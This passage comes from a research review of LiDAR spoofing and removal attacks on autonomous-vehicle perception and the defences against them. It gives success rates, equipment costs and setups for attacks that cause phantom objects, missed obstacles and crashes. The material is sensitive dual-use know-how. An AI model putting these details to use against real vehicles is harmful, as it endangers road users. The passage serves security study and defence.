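Randomised pulse timing spreads the points of a phantom along their beams. Sato and colleagues used the timing variation they measured to calculate a typical spread of 1.5 metres for the Helios and 26 metres for the Livox Horizon. They then simulated this spread for five sensors and five detectors. The success rate for injecting a car fell from 80–100 per cent to an average of 16–34 per cent.

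The benefit of randomisation depended heavily on the detector's training data. With the same randomisation, attacks on PointPillars succeeded on average 10 per cent of the time when it was trained on Apollo's data and 100 per cent of the time when it was trained on nuScenes. Testing the sensor alone would therefore not show how well the defence works in a particular vehicle.

Randomised timing does not stop HFR because the attack does not need to predict the pulses. In a driving simulator, Sato and colleagues ran Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stationary car and applied the removal rates they had measured. With the Helios, which randomises its timing, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs if the attack began at least 17 metres away. With the XT32, which uses fingerprinting, it never crashed in ten runs at any starting distance. By 2025, adaptive HFR had overcome the XT32's fingerprinting, so the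 earlier result showed resistance to only one removal attack.

Manufacturers could use more complex fingerprints, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If each measurement uses N pulses, each pulse can have only 1/N of the power and the sensor's range falls by a factor of roughly √N. Four pulses would halve the range. Randomised timing does not reduce range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

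A successful removal attack may leave little of the point cloud to repair. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a jammed point cloud as nearly random noise from which software cannot recover the scene. It proposes working instead from the full waveform, the record of received light that the sensor uses to calculate its points.

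### Physical consistency checks

Several software defences also look for points that could not have come from a real scene. A nearby car should produce thousands of points unless something hides most of it, so a nearby "car" with 200 points and nothing in front of it is suspicious. Sato and colleagues point out that an attacker who can inject a complete car defeats these defences, though they managed such an injection only on the VLP-16.

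HFR leaves a different trace, a cloud of randomly scattered points that rarely occurs otherwise. Sato and colleagues expect software to detect it easily, and suggest that the vehicle could then slow down. Slowing down would make a crash less likely, but would still let an attacker disrupt traffic.

When a vehicle uses LiDAR to work out its own position, another check is to compare that estimate with the movement its inertial sensors measure. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tests this defence against false points that shift the estimated position, even in cities and buildings with many real features to rely on. The defence detected the attacks and reduced the drift in estimated position. To evade it, an attacker would have to deceive both sensors consistently, which may be possible, since sound can make some accelerometers and gyroscopes report false movement.

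Some false points come from real reflections. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, produced them with ordinary mirrors costing about $60. If a mirror 8 metres from the LiDAR reflects its beam onto a wall 5 metres further on, the light returns by the same route and the sensor records a surface 13 metres away, behind the mirror. In trials with a vehicle running Autoware, these false points caused emergency braking. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the beams that would have hit it. Randomised timing does not help against mirrors, because the returning pulses are the LiDAR's own.

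### Camera-LiDAR fusion

A camera image of an empty road could expose a phantom car, but a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data does not necessarily check one against the other. Phantoms fooled LoGoNet, the only detector in ATLAS that uses a camera, 37 per cent of the time, even though its camera images were unaltered. This was slightly more often than they fooled most of the single-sweep detectors that use only LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses images to enrich the LiDAR data, so a strong LiDAR signal can produce a detection even when the images do not support it.

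Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, consider an attacker who deceives the camera and LiDAR together by projecting an infrared image and injecting matching LiDAR points. They simulated this by pasting a picture and a cluster of points into 400 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object near the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded for 176 of 200 phantom cars and 166 of 200 phantom pedestrians, or 85.5 per cent overall.

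These results do not show that the false image contributed anything. The detector was based on PointPillars, which is designed for LiDAR data, and Khan and Hasan did not report how often the false points succeeded alone. In the 2023 simulations by Sato and colleagues, a complete phantom car fooled a LiDAR-only PointPillars detector in every test. Measuring the effect of coordination would require comparing false points alone, a false image alone, and the two together, both when aligned and when misaligned.

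Khan and Hasan also assumed that both physical attacks had already worked. A real attacker would have to estimate how the vehicle's camera and LiDAR are aligned and, while the vehicle was moving, make both signals arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other. Khan and Hasan acknowledged that sunlight, sensor noise and timing errors could interfere, and left the hardware trial to future work.

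### Whether the attacks are practical on the road

In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that fooling a detector does not prove that an attacker can cause harm. A false object must also survive sensor fusion and tracking and change the vehicle's plan. It has to appear very close to force hard braking directly, and they consider it difficult to inject objects within 5 metres of a modern sensor. Spoofers can also spoof only a limited number of points across a limited angle.

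The 2025 road trials weaken this argument in the case of removal attacks, which worked against a newer sensor at 60 km/h and from a long distance. The equipment was not prohibitively expensive. The spoofer cost about $2,300, and the general laboratory instruments and a laptop cost about $11,400. However, the researchers had a straight, flat private road, knew the height of the LiDAR in advance and stood 2 metres from the lane. The vehicle that crashed was moving at 5 km/h and used an older LiDAR.

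There is a stronger case that injection is impractical, since nobody in these trials placed a chosen pattern in a sensor with randomised timing. But an attacker may not need a false object that is precise or very close. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a more feasible attack, in which a false object at medium range moves for several frames. The vehicle's software predicts that the object will cross its path, so the vehicle brakes hard before the object comes close.

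None of these trials attacked a commercial robotaxi, which may have several LiDARs and undisclosed countermeasures. Sato and colleagues think several spoofers could attack several LiDARs at once, but have not tried it. Before publishing, they reported their results to companies that use LiDAR in highly automated vehicles.
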